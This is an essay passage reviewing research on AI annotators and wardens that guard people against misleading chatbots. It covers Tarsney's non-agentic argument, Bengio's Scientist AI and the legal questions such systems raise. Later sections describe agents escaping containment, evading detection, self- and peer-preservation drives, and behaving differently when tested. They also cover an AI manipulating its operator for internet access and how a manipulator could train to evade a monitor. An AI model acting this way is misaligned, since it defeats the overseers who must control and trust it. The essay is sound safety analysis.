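Other label studies have found effects mainly on belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of UK adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to readers but had limited other effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a comparison by Wittenberg and colleagues between labels about a post's AI origin and labels about its potential to mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the origin labels alone had little effect on people's intentions to engage with the posts, and warnings about harm were better suited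 to discouraging sharing.

A label about motive is closer to the car example, and it too had little effect on decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for books, a random fifth of which were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about the share expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

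The car buyer already knows that the dealer wants to sell her a car. She lacks the information about the rival's award, and a "Sponsored" label doesn't supply it.

### When the annotation is wrong

People also follow annotations that are wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe.

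The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. When participants had to view ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment fell by 4.5 points, a change that was not statistically significant. This average hides two harmful effects. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labelled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it gave an unsure response. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it labelled only three of the 20 true ones as true and four as false, and gave unsure responses for the rest.

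Later systems have done better. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received AI replies tailored to them moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 for a control group. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web, and then rated the headline again.

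| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust in them about as much as correct verdicts raised it. A chatbot that always gave a definite verdict would therefore have to be right slightly more than half the time to raise that trust overall. These chatbots correctly identified 80% to 91% of the true headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 had rejected more true headlines than it confirmed, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Readers in both studies seem to have been willing to follow the AI, so the benefit depends largely on how often the AI is right.

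The conditions were favourable because He and colleagues told their chatbots to consult fact-checking sites where possible and took the false headlines from such sites. The study also had no control group that only rated the headlines twice. Some of the change may come from people adjusting their answers to match what the researchers seemed to expect.

Admitting uncertainty has unpredictable effects on belief. When the newer chatbots called a false headline unverifiable, trust in it fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points, whereas DeVerna and colleagues had seen belief rise. Trust in true headlines that the chatbots couldn't verify fell in one experiment and rose slightly in the other. These mixed results are another reason for an annotator to add nothing when it finds no good evidence, although a missing note can also mislead people.

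### What people infer from a missing flag

When some statements carry warnings, people may assume that the system checked the others and found nothing wrong, and so take them to be true. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a short note explaining the policy probably wouldn't remove it.

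This could undo the benefit of a system that covers only a few statements. Suppose an annotator flags 100 of 1,000 false posts, and each flag lowers belief in its post by 20 points. If belief in each of the other 900 rises by 3 points, the total increase (2,700 points) exceeds the total reduction (2,000). With these invented numbers, the annotator would have to flag more than 13% of the false posts to avoid increasing belief in them overall.

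*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with labels on AI-generated images. The study showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 social media posts that combined true and false claims with real and AI-generated images, in equal numbers. People used the "AI-Generated" label to judge the claim, although it describes only the image.

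The labels helped people slightly in rejecting false claims that had AI-generated images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated images and to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. People relied on the labels even when the researchers had put some of them on the wrong images.

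The implied truth effect is one explanation for the extra belief in false claims with real photographs. Another is that the labels drew attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the material.

Even so, three-quarters of the participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms. An annotator's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it protects anyone.

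The problem should be smaller in the dealer's chat window, where an annotator can read every message, than on a review site, where it checks a few posts in a thousand. On the review site, it could distinguish posts it has checked and found sound from posts it hasn't checked. That might reduce the false reassurance, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Who benefited, and for how long

The annotations that changed decisions most described a specific problem while the person was still deciding, and left the choice to them. The evidence for labels about origin or sponsorship is much weaker, and compulsory written replies showed no clear advantage. But these comparisons are between results from different tasks and groups of people. Nobody has yet tested a flag, a note and a track-record warning against each other on the same misleading statements.

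There is little sign that annotations help only one political side. In a study by He and colleagues, correct verdicts from chatbots deliberately given a left-wing or right-wing slant still moved both liberals and conservatives toward the truth. A chatbot whose slant opposed the reader's politics was somewhat less effective at raising trust in true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader. When people could choose their chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

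People who trust AI may need the most help. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative recommendations and reported less manipulation, although the correlations were modest and the researchers measured trust only afterwards. People who did well on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but followed just as many recommendations as others did.

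The participants were adults who take paid online studies. The warden's users averaged 30 years old, and more than half of DISARM's participants used AI daily or almost daily. The results may not hold for children, people who rarely use chatbots, or people in distress who depend on them.

All three experiments with live warnings measured their effects within a single session, which lasted about 30 to 40 minutes for AI Watchdog and DISARM. They can't show whether a warning would still affect a buyer who talks to the dealer's chatbot on Monday and signs the contract on Saturday. Smith and colleagues also note that people tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. That could happen faster outside the laboratory, where manipulation is rarer and more of the warnings would be false alarms.

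## "Non-agentic": whether a weaker system without goals can guard against a stronger one

So far the speaker has mostly been a chatbot doing what a dealer or a campaign wanted. Tarsney also considers a harder case, in which the speaker is an AI agent with its own aims and is more capable than the annotator. Such an agent might persuade its operators to connect it to the internet, supposedly for some harmless purpose, and then use the connection to gather power and resources. Tarsney argues that a weaker annotator could still help protect the operators, as long as the annotator is non-agentic.

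A system is *non-agentic* if it answers or classifies without pursuing goals of its own over time. Whether an annotator is non-agentic depends on what its training rewarded, what it can do once deployed, and whether it keeps its aims from one task to the next. *Research*, a web page from LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A system could therefore be very intelligent but hardly agentic.

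Four possible annotators show how the definition works:

| Annotator | What training rewards | What it can do | Aims it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that scores statements as misleading or not | Matching a fixed set of human labels | Output a number | None |
| Writer of a single note | Imitating text, then satisfying human evaluators | Write one reply | None |
| Writer that searches the web | The same | Run searches, read pages, change its plan | None once the note is finished |
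| Writer trained on reader approval | Readers' reactions to its notes | Write one reply | None in memory, but perhaps a learned tendency to please |

A classifier is the clearest case of a non-agentic system, but even it can become part of an agent. Raymond D, in an online comment on Bengio's work, gives the example of an AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player once somebody treats its outputs as moves. A classifier that scores draft notes by how far they would shift a reader's opinion becomes a persuader if other software automatically publishes the top-scoring draft.

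The writer that searches the web has a narrow goal, which lasts only while it works on a note. It tries a query, reads the results and tries another. An annotator has to search this way to find the rival's award, so a useful one probably has to be slightly agentic.

The writer trained on reader approval is more worrying because its training rewarded it for its effect on people, even though it produces one note at a time and remembers nothing. Tarsney's training plan is partly similar, since it would reward an annotator when its effect on people's beliefs matches what they conclude after sustained inquiry. That is a much better target than approval, but it still rewards the annotator for its effect on people.

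Tarsney could still call the result non-agentic, for the reason he gives about ordinary language models. These models learn to succeed at one-off tasks, and nothing in their training rewards giving a bad answer now for a gain later. For example, they don't deliberately answer badly to convince their designers to give them more computing power.

### The argument

Tarsney's argument has four premises:

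1. Capable non-agentic AI systems will exist alongside agents.
2. Because non-agentic systems have no goals of their own, they have no motive to mislead people.
3. It is easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions (with the relevant information and time to think) than away from them.
4. Where a non-agentic system is less capable than the agent it watches, better information can make up some of the difference.

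He concludes that non-agentic annotators would add a useful layer of defence, even against agents more powerful than themselves. He doesn't think they would be enough, and he wants developers to make the agents trustworthy in the first place.

### Will capable non-agentic systems exist?

In January 2024, when language models mostly answered questions, Tarsney thought it plausible that the first AI with greater-than-human general intelligence would not be recognisably agentic. He also expected strong incentives to build agents on top of language models, because agents would do people's work faster and more cheaply.

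That second expectation has come true. Leading models now routinely work as agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

An operator can take a model trained for agent work and have it write a single note, with no memory and no tools. This limits what the model can do but doesn't remove any tendencies it acquired in training. As a fallback, Tarsney suggests that if language models become agentic above some level of capability, systems slightly below that level could watch the ones above it.

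The fallback requires smaller models to be good enough for the job, and some evidence suggests they are. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, who also ran the warden experiment with people, Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model, was one of the two wardens that best balanced providing protection with avoiding false alarms. But it is an ordinary chat model, so it is non-agentic only in Tarsney's fairly loose sense.

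### Does a system without goals have no motive to mislead?

A system without goals can still mislead people by mistake, through an invented fact or a slanted choice of sources. Tarsney's premise rules out only deliberate deception. Ruling that out would still be valuable, because an annotator that makes unintentional mistakes is less likely to fail exactly when its failure would most help an agent.

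It is less clear that today's language models lack goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, such as self-preservation. Training on human feedback makes this worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators.

One such drive is *peer preservation*, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs (*AI Safety*, 2026). This would be especially bad in an annotator, which might stay silent about the agent it was supposed to watch.

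### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposed solution is *Scientist AI*, a design meant to keep a system from acquiring goals in the first place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as, among other things, a guard that would evaluate an agent's proposed actions and block the risky ones. At its centre is a *Predictor*, which receives a question and returns a probability. The 2026 version works in three stages:

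1. **Relabelling the data.** Most training text becomes a record of who said what. "This car is the safest in its class" becomes "The dealer's website claimed that this car is the safest in its class." Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.
2. **Training.** The Predictor learns to explain why people made these claims, and one of the explanations it must consider is that the claim is true. It therefore has to estimate the probability that the car is the safest separately from the probability that a dealer would say so.
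3. **Deployment.** Ordinary code, which people can inspect, puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. It withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

During training, developers must never reward or select a version of the Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. The Predictor may forecast the effects of an answer, but it is not rewarded for causing them.

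Tarsney's plan to reward an annotator for its effect on readers would break this rule. A compromise might be to train a Predictor on a fixed record of past inquiries to estimate what the car buyer would conclude after research. Separate code could then choose the draft note that seems most likely to lead her to that conclusion. By Raymond D's reasoning, the combined system would still behave somewhat like an agent, but its goal would be written in code that outsiders could check.

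Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with the safety check in place. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into groups by how well they meet the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply that share. Then

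$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, and that $R$ is small because the harms they have in mind require many wrong safety judgements that fit together.

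The risk of disaster depends heavily on how many errors it requires. Suppose a Predictor with random, independent errors misses any given danger 10% of the time. If a disaster requires it to miss 20 separate dangers, the chance is $0.1^{20}$, which is negligible. If one miss is enough, the chance is 10%. The theorem addresses the first situation. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from accidental, uncoordinated mistakes, and leave prompt injection and deliberate misuse for other work. An annotator built this way would be unlikely to collude with an agent, but it could still miss a single clever half-truth.

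The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what the relabelling step must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). According to the summary of Bengio's April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a version to match the leading models would cost billions. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter.

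### Objections to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, since the trusted guard would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run.

This is a good question for a company choosing which AI to deploy. It is less relevant to annotation, because the car buyer doesn't choose the dealer's chatbot and has to deal with it however trustworthy her own AI is.

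The same paper proves that a weaker system can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt sent to a stronger one. This result also applies only partly to a guard that checks statements made to people. A misleading statement has to make sense to a human reader, so its meaning is harder to hide from the guard than that of a prompt, which only the stronger AI has to understand.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter doubted that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. The commenter thought such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world didn't match reality.

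Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in a later paper. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, and because it trains on a fixed dataset, it gains nothing by changing the world to fit its predictions. To pursue a hidden goal, it would have to distort many answers consistently, which training penalises. But they accept that a goal-seeking process could in principle exist inside the network without showing up in its written explanations.

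People could also turn the Predictor into an agent on purpose. Bengio told Wiblin that one could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then take the best one. He sees this as the next step in the research and expects similar safety guarantees to hold. Whether the system is "non-agentic" therefore depends on how operators use it as well as how developers built it, so someone has to keep checking how it is used. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

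### Is it easier to lead people towards the truth?

Tarsney gives two reasons for thinking so. The first is that people naturally move toward their semi-ideal beliefs when they are shown the relevant information and allowed to think. Leading them elsewhere takes more planning and may fail if they come across the wrong piece of evidence. The second is that misleading someone usually involves saying or implying something false, and a liar has to keep each new statement consistent with the earlier ones. This would be especially hard for an AI that doesn't remember all its past conversations. An honest annotator avoids this problem because true statements never contradict each other.

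He adds evidence from ordinary life. Most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets, and people make far more money selling genuine goods than running scams. Great intelligence doesn't make someone irresistibly persuasive either. Plato couldn't get the Syracusans to adopt his ideal state, and Einstein couldn't get the world to give up nuclear weapons.

The consistency argument is weakest for statements that are true but misleading, which are the ones annotators most need to catch. A dealer's chatbot that mentions its own award and omits the rival's has not lied, so it has no false story to keep consistent. The argument about a natural path also assumes that people take time to think, which a buyer may not do during a sales chat.

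Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, in which AI models played all the roles, allow a rough comparison between honest and dishonest persuasion. Without a warden, honest agents got their advisees to make the right decision about 93% of the time, while manipulative agents got the decision they wanted about 32% of the time (both figures adjust for differences between scenarios and models). The advantage of honesty may be smaller than this gap, because many advisees might have chosen correctly without advice, and the simulations didn't include a group that decided alone. The gap itself may also be smaller with people, since manipulative chatbots succeeded in 65.4% of conversations in the human experiment.

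He, Horne and Nevo tested chatbot verdicts on headlines with real readers. Across true and false headlines in both experiments, correct verdicts moved readers' trust in the right direction by an average of 0.91 points on the five-point scale, while wrong verdicts moved it in the wrong direction by an average of 0.68. Nearly all of the difference came from false headlines. But the chatbots' errors were unintentional, and a chatbot that set out to mislead might have moved trust further in the wrong direction.

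Debate between AI systems rests on the same premise. In the 2024 self-play study, language models judged debates about a long text and answered questions about it more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. The judges showed no such gain when a model trained to persuade them argued without an opponent. This supports adding a second voice to the conversation, as an annotator does. But the debaters were evenly matched, so the study doesn't show how a weaker system would fare against a stronger one.

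Tarsney's point about Plato and Einstein has some experimental support. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one advantage a more capable persuader might have, the ability to tailor its arguments to each listener, by giving the manipulative agents a profile of the target's personality and knowledge. The profile made no significant difference in the human experiment or in 9,408 simulated conversations. They note that earlier research on tailored persuasion is mixed, with some studies finding that personal information makes AI messages more persuasive.

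The truth seems to have some advantage, but not enough for an annotator to rely on, especially when the speaker makes only true statements.

### Can better information make up for lower capability?

Tarsney proposes several ways to give the defensive system an advantage over the agent. Developers could give the defensive system full information about the agent, including its inner workings, while giving the agent as little information as possible about the defensive system, perhaps not even revealing that it exists. They could also withhold information from the agent about recent events and the people it talks to, so that it can't easily identify the best moment to deceive someone.

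Some of this is feasible inside an AI company that is testing a new agent, but it is much harder elsewhere. An agent that can search the web can look up recent events and the people it deals with. The buyer's annotator cannot access the inner workings of the dealer's chatbot, and if many buyers use annotators, the dealer will know they exist.

Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations are the most direct test of a weaker guard. In one of their 14 scenarios, which closely matches Tarsney's worry, an AI confined to a closed system tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. In each of seven model families, the most capable model played the manipulator and the least capable played the person it was trying to influence. The warden was the weakest, middle or strongest model of the same family.

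| Warden | Manipulation succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (as capable as the target) | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (as capable as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

The weak warden achieved almost nine-tenths of the strong warden's reduction. This supports Tarsney's conclusion, but it doesn't show that better information was the reason, because the wardens knew less than the manipulators. They couldn't see the manipulators' hidden goals or private reasoning.

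The wardens' main advantage was secrecy. The manipulator's instructions didn't mention a warden, the warden's notes went only to the target, and the target was instructed never to mention them. The manipulator could react to the target's replies, but it had no way to detect the warden's influence on them. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when a manipulator adapts to the warden.

Wardens might protect people much less if the manipulator adapted to them. Their instructions told them to look for false urgency, borrowed authority, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure. A manipulator that knew this could avoid all of them and rely on selective emphasis, as in the hiring task, where the warden helped real people least. If the annotator were a browser plug-in, the dealer could download it, run thousands of practice conversations, and train the chatbot on the ones where the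 annotator added no notes. A fair test would let the manipulator train this way and then measure how much protection remained.

The simulated targets also followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the percentages are better for comparing wardens with each other than for predicting how well they would protect people. Instructing the target to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some of the wardens, so part of the benefit may come from general wariness. Wariness also hinders honest agents. Across the simulations, wardens reduced honest agents' success by 14.8 percentage points.

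### When one success is enough

Tarsney acknowledges that even one or two successful deceptions might be enough to give a misaligned AI a decisive advantage. A guard that stops most attempts may then offer little protection. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-s)^n$:

| Attempts | No warden | Weak warden | Strong warden |
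|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 14% | 11% |
| 5 | 88% | 52% | 44% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 95% | 90% |

To keep the chance of at least one successful manipulation below 10% over 20 attempts, the warden would have to hold the success rate per attempt to about 0.5%, roughly a twentieth of the rate the strong warden achieved. Manipulators succeeded more often in the human experiment, at 30.4% even with a warden. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 84%.

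Real attempts wouldn't be independent of each other. An operator who has refused internet access once may refuse it every time, which would help the warden. But an agent could choose when to try and whom to target. Success rates without a warden ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models, so an agent that picked the easiest situations would succeed more often than the average suggests.

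The table also assumes that failure costs the agent nothing. Tarsney expects people to shut down any agent they know to be pursuing seriously misaligned goals, so a failed attempt could end the agent's chances. Suppose the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or people catch it, and that they catch it after a fraction $c$ of its failed attempts. The chance that it ever succeeds is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,c}$$

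| Share of failed attempts that people catch | With weak warden | With strong warden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 50% | 24% | 19% |
| 100% | 14% | 11% |

Catching half of the failures instead of a tenth helps far more than replacing the weak warden with the strong one. An annotator that guards against agents may therefore help more by reporting suspicious statements to someone who can act on them than by writing better notes. The wardens in these experiments advised only the target, which would leave a manipulator free to try the next person.

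Reporting also produces false alarms. The simulated wardens issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulators as about honest agents, but honest agents still received a fair number. Shutting an agent down after a single warning would remove many harmless agents, so people would have to investigate the reports.

Tarsney also proposes testing agents for deception before deployment. A defensive system could put an agent through thousands of simulated situations, such as a conversation with a gullible high-ranking military officer, and reset its memory after each one. Repetition helps the defensive system here, because an agent that would try to deceive in just 1% of situations would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests.

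Tarsney warns that this is a different task from helping a person who is talking to the agent, and that a defensive system has no natural advantage in it. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it would outside them. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. An agent that recognised the simulated officer as a test could pass all 1,000 tests.

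## Who would run such a system, and under what rules

Whoever runs an annotator decides which statements it checks, which sources it relies on and what readers see. Tarsney suggests three arrangements. A national or international regulator could run the annotator under a law that also taxes the companies whose AI it monitors. AI companies could instead agree on an industry standard and attach notes from reputable outside organisations. The third option is for non-profits to offer a browser plug-in to anyone who wants one. In a fourth arrangement, a platform runs its own system, as with Community Notes.

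| Arrangement | Independence | Reach | Funding | Access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's annotator | Independent of AI companies, but not of the government | Every operator the law covers | Tax on AI operators | The law can make operators supply it |
| Industry standard with outside annotators | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | Products of companies that sign up | Fees from those companies | Companies supply it |
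| Platform's own system | Low | Everyone on the platform | Platform's revenue | Everything on the platform |
| Browser tool | High if users or donors pay | People who install it | Subscriptions or donations | Whatever its user sees |

Tarsney suggests the tax so that AI companies pay for monitoring their products. Monitoring could be expensive compared with the chatbot itself. Forethought assumes that covering a tweet-length post takes about 1,000 tokens. At that rate, annotating a 100-token chatbot reply might take ten times as many tokens as the reply itself, though reusing notes would reduce the number.

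### A regulator's annotator

Singapore already has something similar, although people run it and it also covers human writing. Under a 2019 law known as POFMA, a minister can order someone to display a correction notice alongside a false statement, usually with a link to the government's account of the facts. The statement stays up. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 146 such orders, and another 39 that required internet companies to show the notice to users who had seen the statement.

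The orders can be slow. The Straits Times' *Five years of Pofma* (2024) found an average of 6.25 days between a post and the order, although one day was the most common interval. AI could write the notices faster, but a minister would still need time to approve them.

The larger problem is that ministers decide what counts as false, even when the statement is about the government. An agency independent of ministers might be better. In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden suggests a non-partisan agency for AI policy advice, modelled on the US Congressional Budget Office. Congress set up that office in the 1970s to reduce its own dependence on the president's budget staff. In a survey that *Project ideas* cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. An annotation agency would have a harder job, because it would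 comment on thousands of statements a day rather than a few bills.

### Outside annotators and their customers

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, shows how an outside annotator might support itself. It applies nine published criteria and sells its ratings to consumers, advertisers and AI developers, according to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. *NewsGuard wins free speech ruling in battle with Roger Waters-backed publisher* (Maher, 2025) reports about 40,000 paying subscribers. They would bring in about $2.4 million a year at the $4.95 monthly price given by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much of the company's business comes from firms that advise advertisers on where to place ads.

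This makes NewsGuard vulnerable to pressure on those firms. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded records covering most of NewsGuard's work since 2018. The FTC's chair had accused the company of organising advertising boycotts against conservative outlets. The FTC also approved the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped the merged company from using NewsGuard, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

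NewsGuard (2026) sued, arguing that the FTC was censoring its speech because officials disagreed with its judgements. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation, and dropped the demand in April 2026 after a settlement that placed similar restrictions on three more advertising companies. A judge refused to suspend the restrictions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and appeal judges have since questioned its lawyer about the harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

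An outside annotator would be safer with many small customers than with a few large ones. But $4.95 a month would cover AI checking for only about nine hours of reading, since even one simple check by a cheap model costs roughly 54 cents per hour of reading.

### Platforms and browser tools

A platform's own system reaches everyone on the platform, but the owner can end it at will. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop its US fact-checking programme. Maher quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

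A platform may also own both the chatbot that makes a statement and the system that annotates it. Grok answers questions on X, and versions of Grok also draft notes for X's Community Writer. The company has a reason to prefer notes that make other companies' chatbots look bad. Forethought proposes a "flip test" for such bias, in which testers change the company named in a scenario and leave everything else the same. If the annotator adds a note when a claim comes from a rival's chatbot but not when the same claim comes from the owner's, the difference suggests bias.

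A browser tool avoids this conflict, but few people are likely to install it. Most people have never used any of the earlier tools for annotating web pages. Forethought accepts that most people won't look for such a tool, but hopes that some might buy protection from manipulation as they buy antivirus software. It also suggests building the tools into browsers and platforms, or selling them to experts who advise others. In a similar way, millions of people benefit from weather satellites through forecasts, though hardly any of them look at the data.

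In the car buyer's case, a consumer organisation could run an annotator on dealers' chatbots and publish the results in its car reviews, so that buyers without the tool would benefit too.

### Minimal paternalism

Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism". The dealer can keep advertising its award and a political campaign can keep sending one-sided messages, but the system adds the other side of the argument. This relies on people to respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously, once they have seen both sides. The approach is still paternalistic because the system may add a note that neither the dealer nor the buyer asked for.

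Singapore's government defends its notices in similar terms. When one man refused to display them, the minister ordered Meta and X to display them instead. The responsible ministry's statement, *Minister for Digital Development and Information instructs POFMA Office to issue Targeted Correction Directions* (MDDI), says readers can see both versions and draw their own conclusions.

Singapore's record mostly fits this description. By July 2026, the government had never used its powers under the law to make someone stop communicating a falsehood or to make a platform disable access to one. But it had issued five orders to block websites, which it can do when people ignore other orders. It can also declare a site a repeat offender. The site must then display a warning and may not earn money from its pages. A compulsory annotator would need some penalty for operators who remove its notes, so a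 policy of adding speech could still lead the state to block speech.

Readers may also object to being lectured. Someone who knows that advertisements are one-sided might find it insulting to be told so every time. Letting her hide the notes or turn them off would address this. In the AI Watchdog experiment, warnings that people could dismiss at once worked at least as well as those that required a reply, so there is little evidence for forcing people to engage. But if notes can be turned off, some of the people who most need them won't see them.

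### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law requiring notes would face a constitutional challenge. Colorado passed a law requiring social media companies to show young users a warning about the health effects of social media, and a federal judge blocked it in November 2025. The central issue was the right not to speak (Calvert, 2026, *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*). US courts apply a more lenient test to some compulsory disclosures, mainly of uncontroversial facts about what a company sells, but the judge held that this warning did not qualify (Goldman, 2025, *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*). An appeal is pending.

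NetChoice (2026), the technology trade group that won the Colorado case, makes the same argument against a Minnesota law. Its complaint quotes a 1943 Supreme Court ruling that the government may not force people to express its preferred message. SAVE, a suicide-prevention charity that supports the law, told MPR News (2026) that the lawsuit was really about the power of large technology companies.

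A note about the rival's award might hold up better in court than a general health warning, because it is narrower and anyone can check it. But the dealer could reply that the law forces dealers to carry free advertisements for their competitors. A safer design would probably show the note in a separate panel under the annotator's own name, so that readers don't mistake it for the dealer's speech. The law would still force the dealer to give up the space, and a court might object to that too.

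The objection is stronger when the note disputes an interpretation. In March 2026, Singapore ordered The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, to publish correction notices on its own pages and in The Straits Times. The Online Citizen replied in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that it was complying without agreeing, because its article drew an inference and did not state a false fact. Annotators would meet this reply constantly, since they are supposed to catch implications as well as explicit claims.

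### Political neutrality

Tarsney would accept a compulsory annotator only with very strong assurances that its training was politically neutral, for example that the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would prevent a company from choosing raters who share its politics, but it wouldn't protect minorities. If 70% of a country supports one party, a note slanted towards that party could win 70% approval from a random sample. Bridging would reject the note, but it also suppresses accurate notes that one side refuses to accept.

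Bias could also come from sources other than the raters. Even an annotator trained on faultless feedback could rely on a slanted selection of websites or check one party's messages more often. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the further problem that half the public might see even a perfectly fair system as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader proposed building a separate language model and publishing all its training data. That would let experts look for bias, but most people would still have to decide which experts to trust.

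Singapore's correction orders show why Tarsney prefers notes on all content, or on all AI-generated content, to notes only on content a government dislikes. MDDI (2026) says The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages have received 24 correction orders in six years, roughly a sixth of the national total. An opposition politician, Kenneth Jeyaretnam, had received nine by March 2025, according to The Star's *Opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam issued Pofma order* (2025). The government says both repeatedly published falsehoods. These totals can't show whether the government treats its critics fairly, because they leave out false statements that ministers chose to ignore.

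Adding a note to every statement would remove the choice of targets, but readers would soon stop looking at notes if harmless statements had them too. A usable system would have to check every statement and add notes only where they are needed. Someone then has to decide how misleading a statement must be to get a note, and that decision can favour one side. The operator could reduce this risk by fixing the rule in advance and publishing a random sample of the statements that got no note.

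Restricting notes to AI-generated content creates another imbalance, even with perfect detection. Suppose two campaigns send voters the same half-truth about taxes, but one wrote it with a chatbot and the other hired a copywriter. Only the first campaign's message would get a note. Tarsney argues for treating AI more strictly because of its scale and speed, but these hardly matter if both campaigns reach the same number of voters.

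### Private conversations and lawsuits

To protect the car buyer, an annotator has to read her conversation with the dealer's chatbot, which may include her budget, address and details about her health. If a regulator ran the annotator, the government would have access to millions of such conversations, which many people would reasonably consider worse than a misleading sales pitch.

One solution is to run the annotator on the buyer's own device. Results with very small wardens suggest this could work for spotting manipulation. To find the rival's award, the annotator could search for safety awards in that class of car without sending anything else from the chat. The search would still reveal what she is shopping for, but far less than the whole conversation would.

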